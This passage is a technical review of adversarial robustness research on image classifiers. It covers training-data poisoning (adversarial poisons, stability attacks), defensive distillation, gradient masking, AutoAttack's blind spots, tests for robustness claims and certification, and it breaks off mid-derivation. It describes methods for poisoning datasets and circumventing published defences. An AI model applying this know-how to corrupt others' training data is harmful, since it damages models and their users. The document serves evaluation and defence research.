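Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, avoided the two-level problem completely. They trained one network on clean images, fixed its weights θ*, and attacked the training set:

$$\max_{\|p_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i L\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+p_i),\,y_i\big)$$

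A new ResNet-18 had 6.25% test accuracy after training on images perturbed with 250 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, with their original labels. Training on clean data gave 94.56%. An accuracy of 6.25% is worse than random guessing, so the network must have learned something systematically wrong. With half the perturbation budget, accuracy was 40.14%.

The poisoning works like the mislabelled-data experiment of Ilyas and colleagues in reverse. If an attack makes the original network classify a dog picture as a cat, the picture contains non-robust cat features but is still labelled "dog". A new network trained on such pictures learns that cat features mean "dog", so it classifies real cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues tested this by perturbing all the images of one class towards the same wrong class, and the new network confused exactly those pairs of classes. When they instead labelled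 each poisoned image with the class the original network assigned to it, test accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

The network trained on the poisons classified 99.99% of them correctly but only 6.16% of the clean originals. Each original is within 8/255 of an image that the network memorised with the right label, so almost every original is an adversarial example for that network. A network can therefore fit a training image perfectly without being robust around it.

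### Changing the training procedure

The results above come from standard training on a completely altered dataset. Under other conditions, the poisons are much less reliable. The table below compares the original results with two tests by Hapuarachchi and Xiong, one on a pretrained ResNet-50 and the other on a VGG19 that they adversarially trained at 4/255. All figures are clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

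| Poison | Original result, ResNet-18 | Pretrained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTGA | 33.29% | 55.32% | 83.41% |
| Unlearnable examples | 19.93% | 30.76% | 72.41% |
| Adversarial poisons | 6.25% | 76.56% | 85.11% |

Adversarial training on clean data gives about 85% accuracy in the same set-up, so adversarial training removes nearly all of NTGA's effect and all of the adversarial poisons' effect. Similarly, in the original papers, Fowl and colleagues found that adversarial training restored accuracy to 83.01%, and Huang and colleagues found that it restored accuracy to about 79%. It works because the network must correctly classify every image within the perturbation budget around each poisoned image, which includes the clean original if the budget is large enough.

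Defences that need less computation can also work. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite experiments in which converting images to greyscale or compressing them as JPEGs weakened several poisons, including NTGA. In another experiment, researchers estimated the noise that a linear classifier was picking up and removed it from the images, which raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on NTGA data from 40.78% to 82.21%.

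Even with ordinary training, the results vary. Like Fowl and colleagues, Huang and colleagues tried adversarial noise made separately for each image, but they found that it didn't stop networks from learning. The 76.56% in the table is closer to their finding than to the original 6.25%. Pretraining may partly explain the 76.56%, since the ResNet-50 had learned useful features before it was trained on poisoned data, but it doesn't explain why the two groups' results differed.

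A model can also be fairly accurate when only a small share of its training images are clean. When Fowl and colleagues left 10% of the CIFAR-10 images unaltered, accuracy was 85.34%, slightly more than the 82.30% from training on the clean tenth alone. Poisoning still benefits the data owner here, because the poisoned images contribute very little to accuracy, but it doesn't ruin the model.

Adversarial training does not defend against every poison. One-Pixel Shortcut, which changes a single pixel in each image, left the adversarially trained VGG19 with 12.20% accuracy. Training at 4/255 covers small changes to all the pixels at once, but a large change to one pixel can exceed that limit.

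### Stability attacks

Adversarial training is meant to make models robust as well as to recover clean accuracy. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) asked whether the recovered models are also robust, and designed poisons, which they call stability attacks, to prevent that robustness.

The theory uses a simple statistical setting. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong number with mean y, and d weak numbers with mean μy, where μ is much smaller than 1. All the numbers have the same standard deviation σ. Suppose that μ is 0.1, d is 300 and σ is 0.25, and that the attacker may shift each number by 0.2.

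As in the earlier toy case with 101 numbers, the best classifier for clean data relies heavily on the weak numbers, which makes it almost perfect on clean examples but almost always wrong under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong number is right 99.9% of the time under the same attack.

Adversarial training would normally find this robust classifier. For a linear classifier in this setting, training with a budget b moves each number's mean towards zero by b, and any number whose mean reaches zero gets no weight. The poisoner can exploit this by shifting every number *towards* the example's label. Tao and colleagues call this a hypocritical perturbation because it makes the data look better.

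| Training data | Training budget | Strong mean: before → after | Weak mean: before → after | Robust classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2 | 1 → 0.8 | 0.1 → 0 | Yes |
| Shifted by 0.2 against the label | 0.2 | 0.8 → 0.6 | −0.1 → 0 | Yes |
| Shifted by 0.2 towards the label | 0.2 | 1.2 → 1 | 0.3 → 0.1 | No |
| Shifted by 0.2 towards the label | 0.3 | 1.2 → 0.9 | 0.3 → 0 | Yes |

When the poison shifts the data towards the label, adversarial training only undoes the shift. Tao and colleagues prove that the best linear classifier is then the same fragile one that standard training finds on clean data. They also prove that removing the weak numbers takes a training budget of at least ε + μ (0.3 here). For any data distribution, a budget of 2ε is enough in theory, because every point within ε of an original example is within 2ε of its poisoned copy.

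To make these perturbations for photographs, they adversarially trained a ResNet-18 for ten epochs against small attacks of up to 2/255, then changed each training image by up to 8/255 to lower that network's loss. A slightly robust network worked better for this than an ordinary one. They then adversarially trained new ResNet-18 networks on the changed images and attacked those networks at 8/255.

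| Training images | Training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| NTGA | 8/255 | 82.99% | 45.36% |
| Unlearnable examples | 8/255 | 83.67% | 47.25% |
| Adversarial poisons | 8/255 | 77.35% | 46.13% |
| Hypocritical | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Hypocritical | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

The older poisons hardly affect robustness, while the hypocritical perturbations lower it by more than 11 points. The hypocritical perturbations also raise clean accuracy by about 6 points, so someone who checked only clean accuracy would prefer the poisoned data. The attack transferred to five other architectures, which Tao and colleagues tested with 20-step PGD. On a WideResNet, for example, accuracy under PGD fell from 53.91% to 41.07%.

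Increasing the training budget to 14/255 fully restores robust accuracy, but clean accuracy is about two points lower than with the original data. Some of that recovery may come from training on stronger attacks, which might also improve robustness on the original images. Tao and colleagues add that finding the right budget takes several adversarial training runs and that very large budgets can make it hard for the network to learn at all.

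The attack shows that small changes to training data can affect robustness, but the training procedure matters more. The poison removed about a quarter of the network's robust accuracy, whereas switching to standard training removes all of it. Tao and colleagues used standard training on the original images and on each of five poisoned sets, and all six networks had 0.00% accuracy under 20-step PGD.

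### Using small changes to create robustness

None of those five poisons was meant to make a network robust, so their failure under standard training doesn't rule out a helpful perturbation. One exists in the simple statistical setting, where the poisoner can leave the strong number unchanged and shift each weak number by 0.1 against the label. The weak numbers then have a mean of zero, so standard training with unlimited data gives them no weight and produces the robust classifier. The shift uses only half the poisoner's budget.

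However, the size of the shift has to be nearly exact. The table gives the accuracy of the best linear classifier for each version of the training data, on unaltered examples and under an attack of 0.2.

| Shift of each weak number | Weak mean in training data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 towards the label | 0.30 | 100% | 0% |
| None | 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.09 against the label | 0.01 | 100% | 98% |
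| 0.10 against the label | 0 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 0.11 against the label | −0.01 | 99.7% | 35% |
| 0.15 against the label | −0.05 | 7% | 0% |
| 0.20 against the label | −0.10 | 0% | 0% |

A poisoner who wants to ruin clean accuracy can shift every weak number against the label as far as the budget allows. A shift of 0.15 already causes most of the loss in accuracy, and 0.20 causes the rest. Making a classifier robust requires a shift of almost exactly the right size, and overshooting by 10% loses most of the benefit. In photographs, non-robust features differ in strength, and nobody knows their strengths in advance.

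For real images, adv-KIP and the method Wu, Li and colleagues used to build their full-size dataset are constructive versions of poisoning in this sense, since both optimise training images to lower the worst-case test loss under standard training. The adv-KIP networks failed against AutoAttack, but the fine-tuned networks of Wu, Li and colleagues partly withstood it at smaller perturbation budgets.

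This aim is easy to confuse with defending against poisoning, because papers on both often describe their results as "robust". A defence against poisoning tries to recover normal accuracy from poisoned training data. Converting the poisoned images to greyscale may achieve that, but it doesn't particularly protect the network against an attacker who later changes a test image. Adversarial training helps with both problems by changing the training procedure.

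### Is damage really easier?

There is strong evidence that, under standard training, changing the data can lower accuracy more easily than it can create robustness. Three quite different methods reduced accuracy from above 90% to between 6% and 33% with changes of at most 8/255, and Tao and colleagues got between 8.60% and 22.72% in their own tests of the same methods. Methods for creating robustness have been allowed to change the data much more freely, yet none has produced a network with useful robustness to perturbations of that size.

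Part of the reason is that making a network robust is harder than ruining its accuracy. To ruin accuracy, a poison only has to make the network learn one misleading pattern that affects most test images. A robust dataset has to train the network to recognise the objects while leaving no pattern that an attacker could exploit within the perturbation budget around each test image.

Poisoners can also measure their success more reliably than defenders can. Clean accuracy is easy to measure exactly, so a fall to 6% shows that the poison worked. Measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack, and data optimised against PGD may only make a network robust to PGD. This is less of a problem for stability attacks, because any successful attack on the trained network proves damage.

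The failures of poisons under adversarial training limit the claim that small data changes "reliably" do harm, but the asymmetry remains because robust datasets are meant for standard training, where poisons are strongest. The failures also show that a dataset's effect depends on how people train on it. This is a bigger problem for poisoners, whose victims can escape the poison by changing the training procedure. The maker of a robust dataset has a cooperative user and could publish the images with recommended settings, such as the data augmentation that helped with the robust-features dataset.

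## Why does claimed robustness keep failing, and how should a claim be tested?

Adv-KIP is one of many defences that did badly against later attacks after doing well against those its inventors tried. Researchers have been refuting published defences since 2016, often within months of publication. The failures have enough in common to suggest which tests a robust dataset should pass before anyone relies on it.

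### When a new attack refutes a claim

A robustness claim covers a set of permitted changes, such as all changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, so if another attack searches the same set and results in lower accuracy, it proves that the original figure was too high. AutoAttack refuted the adv-KIP results this way, using the same 8/255 limit as PGD.

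An attack with a larger budget searches a bigger set than S, so a low score against it doesn't contradict a higher score on S. C2R's accuracy of less than 5% at 8/255 is consistent with its 18.95% at 2/255 and shows only that the method's robustness is narrow. Similarly, when Wang and Horne rotated test images, a network trained on the robust-features dataset did worse than an ordinary one, but nobody had claimed that the dataset protects against rotation.

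Attacks in another norm need more care, because the sets can overlap. An ℓ2 attack that puts its whole budget of 0.5 into one pixel value goes far outside an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If it spreads the change evenly over all pixel values, it stays well inside, and a resulting adversarial example would refute an ℓ∞ claim. So we should check whether the adversarial example lies in S, whatever attack produced it.

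An attack that uses the weights doesn't refute a defence meant to work only against attackers who cannot see them. The claims about robust datasets cover attackers with full access, so any successful attack within the budget counts against those claims.

### Defensive distillation

One early defence that failed relied almost entirely on changing the training dataset. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) kept the training images and changed only their labels. They trained one network, replaced each image's label with the probabilities that network gave to the ten classes, and trained a second network of the same design on the images with their new labels. Neither training run involved attacks.

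Both networks trained at a high "temperature" T, which means dividing the logits by T before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Papernot and colleagues set T back to 1 at test time. They thought the softer labels would discourage overconfident predictions and make the network's output change more smoothly around each image.

The initial tests of defensive distillation used an attack that aims for a chosen wrong class by making large changes to a few pixels, altering at most 112 input values. On MNIST, the attack reached its target class in 95.89% of attempts against an ordinary network and 0.45% against a network distilled at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, distillation reduced the success rate from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then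 tested FGSM on MNIST with a budget of 0.3 and reported that distillation reduced its success rate from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

Two quite different attacks seemed to support the claim because both relied on gradients that distillation had nearly eliminated. During training at T = 100, the network needs a logit gap of 500 to produce the probabilities that a gap of 5 would produce at T = 1. The gap is still 500 when T returns to 1, so the cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

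Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured this growth. The sum of the absolute values of the ten logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in a distilled one. They divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient and made small changes to how the attack selects pixels. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels on average. The comparison is slightly unfair because they had adapted the attack to the distilled network, but there is no sign that distillation helped.

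Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), published a month later, introduced three attacks, which measure the size of a change by the number of altered pixels, the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ∞ norm respectively. All three succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image tried. Each attack searches for the smallest change that works and counts as successful however large that change is, so a 100% success rate means little without the size of the changes. On distilled CIFAR-10 networks, the average ℓ∞ change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class was 0.023, up from 0.013 on ordinary networks. Distillation may therefore have made the attack somewhat harder, but 0.023 is still only about 6/255 of a pixel's range.

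Papernot and colleagues had seen the vanishing gradients and welcomed them as reduced sensitivity to the input. At T = 100, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. But they used 32-bit arithmetic, which starts to lose precision at around 10⁻³⁸, so they could have inferred from the same measurement that their attack had stopped working.

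### Defences that hide their gradients

Later defences interfered with gradients in other ways. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the main ones. A defence may contain a step that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. It may alter the image or the network at random, so that each gradient is different. Or it may pass the image through a network many times, which can make the gradient vanish or explode.

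*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) presents an attack for each cause. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so PGD gets no information from the gradient. But a rounded image looks much like the original, so an attacker can run the real defence forwards and then compute the gradient as if rounding had changed nothing. Against a randomised defence, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

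They tested these techniques on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and circumvented seven. The two that survived both used adversarial training.

Researchers then began attacking their own defences more seriously, but this didn't solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to use adaptive attacks. In their AutoAttack paper from the same year, Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 published models. All but one scored lower than originally reported, often by more than ten points.

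Some of these re-evaluations matter more than others. If a better attack lowers an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 45% to 44%, the reported number was slightly too high, but the defence still works. The model whose accuracy fell from 89.48% to 0.00% in Croce and Hein's tests was never robust.

### AutoAttack can fail too

AutoAttack made evaluations much more comparable, but researchers have since found defences that it badly overrates. The clearest recent case in image classification is the defence with dummy classes, which Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024. With K real classes, let y + K be the spare class paired with class y. A prediction of either counts as correct, so an attack succeeds only when

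$$\max(z_y,\;z_{y+K})\;<\;\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i$$

Standard attacks can meet their objective just by raising z_{y+K}. Yu and colleagues designed an attack that instead lowers both logits, with more weight on whichever is larger, so it can put more weight on the spare class once the image has moved there.

| Training method with dummy classes | Dataset | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | Attack by Yu and colleagues |
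|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 88.81% | 62.71% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | CIFAR-10 | 80.65% | 57.81% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training | CIFAR-10 | 89.51% | 63.80% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | 70.71% | 29.56% | 25.20% | 10.55% |

MART and consistency training are variants of adversarial training. On the CIFAR-10 network in the top row, the new attack took three steps to beat the final result AutoAttack reached after about 4,900. The defence may even have reduced robustness, because a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training had 46.99% accuracy under AutoAttack in experiments by Tao and colleagues. However, that ResNet-18 had lower clean accuracy, and the training settings may have differed.

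PGD had usable gradients on that network but optimized the wrong objective. An attack that rescaled the logits to prevent vanishing gradients did no better, leaving 65.14% accuracy, slightly more than PGD did.

Boytsov and colleagues produced an even larger gap by combining gradient masking with randomness. Their ensemble chose one of three networks at random for every query. Each network was a denoiser followed by a classifier, as in their earlier masking result, but here they had adversarially trained the classifiers at a small budget of 2/255. They attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, adding the attacks one after another.

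| Model | Clean accuracy | After gradient attacks | After adding Square | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random ensemble of three | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

Gradient attacks barely affected either model. Square revealed the single network's weakness but not the ensemble's. The ensemble may use a different network to answer each query, so its scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the image, which makes it hard to identify which of Square's random changes helped.

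The adaptive attack was very simple. The denoiser hardly alters an image, so Boytsov and colleagues created adversarial examples for the classifier alone and gave them to the whole model. An attacker who knew how the model worked would probably try this early.

Some of the failures may come from how people use AutoAttack. It warns users when a model appears to be random, and RobustBench doesn't accept such models. But Boytsov and colleagues followed the warning by using the version intended for random models, which averages gradients, and they added the Square attack. Randomness alone didn't make that version fail. Ensembles of three different adversarially trained architectures, without denoisers, scored 29% to 47% under AutoAttack, slightly below their members' average under ordinary PGD.

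Networks trained on a robust dataset are easier to test in one respect. They normally have no random parts, spare classes or rounding steps, so any masking must come from the weights. But a claim about a dataset is broader, since it covers every network that someone might train on the data.

### Tuning against the test

A common mistake in these cases was to tune a defence against the same attack later used to evaluate it. Papernot and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 100 and found that their attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24.67% at 5, 1.34% at 20 and 0.45% at 100. They recommended using such results to choose the temperature. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their stronger ℓ2 attack. They found no relationship between temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the classifier (a correlation of −0.05), so raising the temperature had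 helped only against the weaker attack.

Keeping the test images separate doesn't solve this problem. A score is the sum of the true robust accuracy and the amount by which the attack overestimates it, so choosing the highest score favours settings where either is high. Suppose true robust accuracy varies between training settings with a standard deviation of 1 point, while the overestimate varies independently with a standard deviation of 5. If both follow normal distributions, the best of ten settings will score about 7.8 points above the average, but only 0.3 points of that gain will be true robust accuracy. The other 7.5 points will be overestimate, which will remain if we run the same attack on new images.

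Another mistake was to treat an attack as strong because it broke ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that the attack used on defensive distillation was never claimed to be optimal, so stopping it was little evidence that the defense would stop other attacks. They advised researchers to find out *why* an attack fails. If the cause is the scale of the logits or a denoiser that blocks the gradient, a small modification will probably make the attack work.

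### Tests for a robust dataset

The tests below would have caught most of the failures described here, but no fixed list of tests can replace an attack designed for the model in question. Each test can miss something, so a good score on one isn't enough.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-free attack | Gradients that mislead the attacker | Weaknesses that random search is too slow to find |
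| Several losses, including ones based on logits | A loss that gives poor directions | A goal that all the losses get wrong |
| Rescaled logits | Gradients lost to rounding | A jagged loss surface |
| More steps and restarts | A search that stopped too early | Gradients that are zero or wrong everywhere |
| Growing budgets | An attack that fails even when success is easy | Moderate overestimates |
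| Examples transferred from other networks | Weaknesses hidden by the model's own gradients | Weaknesses that other networks don't share |
| Several architectures and random seeds | Results that depend on one network or run | A flaw common to all of them |
| The same network trained on ordinary data | Robustness that doesn't come from the dataset | An attack that is too weak for both networks |
| Model selection without the test attack | Scores inflated by choosing favourable runs | Masking that arises without selection |

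Researchers should combine the results of different attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does. If two attacks each leave 50% accuracy but no image is classified correctly under both, the robust accuracy is 0%, yet reporting the lower of the two averages would give 50%.

Gradient-free attacks are useful partly because they should normally be weaker than PGD. Boytsov and colleagues ran a version of PGD that estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, it left 53% accuracy, compared with 42% for ordinary PGD. On an ordinary ResNet-18 behind a denoiser, it was the stronger attack, leaving 5% accuracy compared with 88% for ordinary PGD.

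The choice of loss matters even when attacking undefended networks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacks using the best of several losses found adversarial examples about three times closer to the original image than attacks using the worst, cross-entropy. Rescaling the logits is easy to add to an attack, but it doesn't always make the attack succeed. FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the logits were divided by the distillation temperature T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

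More steps and restarts help only if the attack sometimes succeeds. If one run from a random starting point fools the model on a given image with probability 0.1, at least one of five independent runs will succeed 41% of the time, and at least one of fifty will succeed 99.5% of the time. But if the gradient is zero everywhere, extra runs don't help. A plateau in accuracy, like the one Ilyas and colleagues found with long PGD runs, therefore can't rule out gradient masking.

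We can test a robustness claim by increasing the attacker's budget to levels where we know how far accuracy must fall. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square. The classifier must then give the same answer for all of them, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 10%. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so accuracy must be zero unless the classifier always predicts the same class. The models with denoisers failed this test. Their measured accuracy fell slowly as the budget grew and was still above zero at a budget of 1.

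A transfer attack should use images that another network misclassifies with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner ran their attack until the wrong class's logit led by a chosen margin. Nearly all the examples transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks at a margin of about 20, but they needed a margin of 40 to transfer at the same rate to a distilled network. Someone who had stopped at the smallest successful change might have concluded that the distilled network was safe. Larger margins usually require larger perturbations, but the examples must still be within the perturbation budget.

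Tests of a robust dataset especially need a control network with the same architecture, trained on ordinary photographs. Researchers should train it with the same augmentation, optimiser and number of epochs, and test it with the same attacks. Otherwise, an effect of the architecture or training recipe could look like an effect of the data. Researchers should select models by clean accuracy, or by robustness to an attack quite different from those in the final test. If they use several seeds, they should also report the worst run, since one fragile network disproves a claim that the dataset makes every network robust.

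### What certification adds

Passing all these tests still gives only an upper bound on robustness. A certificate gives a lower bound, because it proves that no permitted change can alter the prediction for a particular image. For any one network,

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

If a classifier is certified robust on 25% of the test images and still classifies 40% correctly under the best known attack, its true robust accuracy is between 25% and 40%. A stronger attack within the same perturbation limit could lower the 40% figure, but not below 25%.

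One way to certify a network is to calculate the range of values that each unit can take as the image varies within the budget. These ranges are easy to compute but often much too wide. Suppose that two hidden units both equal an input that can vary between 0.4 and 1.6, and that the output is 0.5 plus the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0.5. But a method that treats the units separately must allow for the first being 0.4 while the second is 1.6, so it gives a lower bound of −0.7 and can't certify a positive output. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer. Engineers can train networks to keep the ranges narrow, but that changes the training procedure, and a robust dataset is supposed to work without such changes.

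Another method is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for it. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the top class wins on a fraction p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 length below

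$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, the network has to be right on 97.7% of the copies to certify the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

We can only estimate p from a sample, which limits the guarantee. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.99993. The certified radius is then at most 3.8σ, or 0.95 when σ is 0.25. Covering every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, and therefore noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.46. That is almost half the brightness range, and so much noise makes a 32-by-32 photograph hard to recognise. Classifying a single image 100,000 times also takes a lot of computation.

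A smoothing guarantee applies to the network and the added noise together, so much of the robustness may come from the noise rather than the dataset. To credit the dataset, researchers would need to apply the same smoothing to a network trained on ordinary images and show that it certifies fewer test images. Each certificate also covers only one trained network, so it can't prove that the dataset will make other networks robust.

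### Applying the tests to adv-KIP

Tsilivis and colleagues ran several of these tests on their own method. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Unless otherwise noted in the table, they are for the simple CNN, which had 67.03% accuracy under PGD.

| Test | Evidence for adv-KIP | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-free attack | 0.03% under Square | Refutes the PGD score |
| Several losses | 66.33% under APGD-CE, 0.00% under APGD-T | Refutes the PGD score |
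| Rescaled logits | No result | Cause of masking unconfirmed |
| More steps and restarts | 20 PGD steps, compared with at most 10 while making the data | Failed to expose the problem |
| Growing budgets | Smaller budgets only | No check that attacks succeed at large budgets |
| Transferred examples | No result | Unknown |
| Architectures and seeds | ResNet20 at 0.20% under PGD; three seeds for each network | Refutes transfer to all networks |
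| Ordinary-data baseline | For kernels only | Effect on networks uncertain |
| Model selection | Learning rate and stopping point chosen using PGD | PGD scores probably inflated |

Either Square or APGD-T alone would have been enough to reject the claim at 8/255. The missing results can't change that, because robust accuracy can't be higher than the lowest score already measured.

The missing baseline matters more at small budgets, where some robustness survived AutoAttack. There is no comparison with ordinary training data for any of the networks, including the VGG11 that kept 31.41% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 64/255. Kernels do have that comparison. On MNIST, a kernel predictor fitted to the original images had 0.07% robust accuracy, and one fitted to 40,000 adv-KIP images had 42.94%, although the attack was the same type of PGD used to make the adv-KIP images.

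## Why might standard training miss a robust solution even on good data?

Even if a robust classifier fits a training set perfectly, many other networks would fit it too, and standard training may find one of those instead. This may partly explain why the robust-features dataset did poorly, and research on kernels and on gradient descent gives the idea some support.

### Splitting a kernel predictor into features

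The neural tangent kernel, which measures how training on one image changes the prediction for another, offers a way to list a model's features and delete some of them exactly. Tsilivis and Kempe start from the matrix of similarities between all n training images and split it into eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ. The predictor after long training is then a sum of n functions:

$$\Theta(X,X)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i v_i v_i^{\top},\qquad f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}f^{(i)}(x),\qquad f^{(i)}(x)=\lambda_i^{-1}\,\Theta(x,X)\,v_i v_i^{\top}y$$

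Each eigenvector is a pattern of values across the training images, and vᵢᵀy measures how well that pattern matches the labels. Tsilivis and Kempe treat each f⁽ⁱ⁾ as a feature, which can classify images by itself. They measure its usefulness by its accuracy on held-out images, and its robustness by its accuracy after an FGSM attack on that feature alone, at the usual budgets. Their standard for robustness is lenient, since they count a feature as robust if its accuracy under attack is clearly above zero.

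They examined kernels of fully connected networks with one to five layers and convolutional networks with one or two. The tasks were classifying MNIST digits and telling cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. The features looked similar across architectures. One of the top five seemed to represent an image's dominant colour, and another its horizontal edges. Many lower-ranked features predicted the label well but failed under attack, and these looked like noise to people.

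The robust features mostly had the largest eigenvalues. This is plausible from the case of a linear kernel, where a large eigenvalue corresponds to a direction along which the training images vary a lot. If the images lie at about ±3 along one direction and ±0.2 along another, a shift of 0.4 can change the sign of the second feature but not the first. Gradient descent fits the features with large eigenvalues first, so a very wide network learns mostly robust features early in training and adds the useful but fragile ones later.

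### Keeping only the robust features

Tsilivis and Kempe then ranked the features by robustness and built new kernels from the r most robust ones, keeping their original eigenvalues. They attacked each new predictor with FGSM and ten-step PGD. On cars and aeroplanes, the predictors had some robustness, which peaked at an intermediate number of features. On the ten classes of MNIST, they could not get non-trivial accuracy without reducing robustness. They conclude that a standard model's robust features are unlikely to be enough for robust classification, at least for the models they tested.

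In one way, this is a more favourable test than any dataset could offer, because the researchers removed features from the predictor itself, while filtering images can only discourage a network from using them. Scoring the features one at a time may partly explain the failure. Suppose the correct answer for an image is positive, one feature gives +3, another gives −2, and an attack can lower each by 1. The first feature alone stays positive at +2, but the sum falls from +1 to −1, making the prediction wrong.

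The experiment selects only among the features of a fixed kernel, so it doesn't rule out every way of removing non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues built their dataset from the features of an adversarially trained network, which may differ from the kernel's.

### How adversarial training changes the kernel

To find out how different, Tsilivis and Kempe trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, once normally and once against 20-step PGD at 8/255. They computed the network's own kernel on the same batch of images throughout training and measured the distance between kernels A and B as

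$$d(A,B)=1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(AB^{\top})}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}$$

This measure is zero when B is a positive multiple of A, so it captures only the kernel's rotation, not its growth. Under both kinds of training, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed. Under adversarial training, it rotated further but stopped rotating and growing after a few epochs. Under standard training, it kept growing, to a size orders of magnitude larger. This fits the earlier evidence that logits keep growing on a fixed dataset, since scaling up a ReLU network's weights enlarges both its outputs and its kernel.

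Adversarial training also concentrated the kernel on its largest eigenvalues. The share of the top 20, measured by the sum of their squares, rose and stayed well above its level in standard training. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that adversarial training both creates new robust features and gives robust features more weight. The claim about weight is partly an inference, because they had linked large eigenvalues to robustness only for fixed kernels. One result on MNIST is consistent with it. When they trained against single-step FGSM, which can leave a network vulnerable to multi-step attacks, the share of the top eigenvalues fell below its level in standard training.

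Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, also found that adversarial training quickly leads to a different kernel from standard training. When they fixed the kernel from adversarial training and trained on top of it without any attacks, the resulting classifier was still somewhat robust. So standard training can produce robustness when it starts from suitable features, but those features came from adversarial training.

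In a smaller experiment, Tsilivis and Kempe froze the kernel at the start of adversarial training, after 25 epochs or after 50, then continued adversarial training. Training didn't collapse, but progress seemed to stall, and the gap between clean and robust accuracy was larger the earlier they froze the kernel. This is a problem for adv-KIP, because its fixed kernel leaves out the changes that seem to matter most. Those changes may not all come early. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) argues that previous studies looked only at the early stage of adversarial training and that the kernel can keep changing after it.

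### What gradient descent prefers

When many networks fit the training data, the algorithm and the architecture determine which one training reaches. Researchers call this preference implicit bias. They mostly study it to explain why networks do well on new data. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) suggests that it may also explain why training produces fragile networks when robust ones exist.

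Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for some two-layer ReLU networks. Such a network computes

$$N(x)=\sum_j v_j\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

and the sign of N gives the class. They assume that training follows the gradient of the logistic or exponential loss continuously, and that the network comes to classify every training example correctly. By an earlier theorem, the weights then grow without limit, while their direction approaches a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of

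$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

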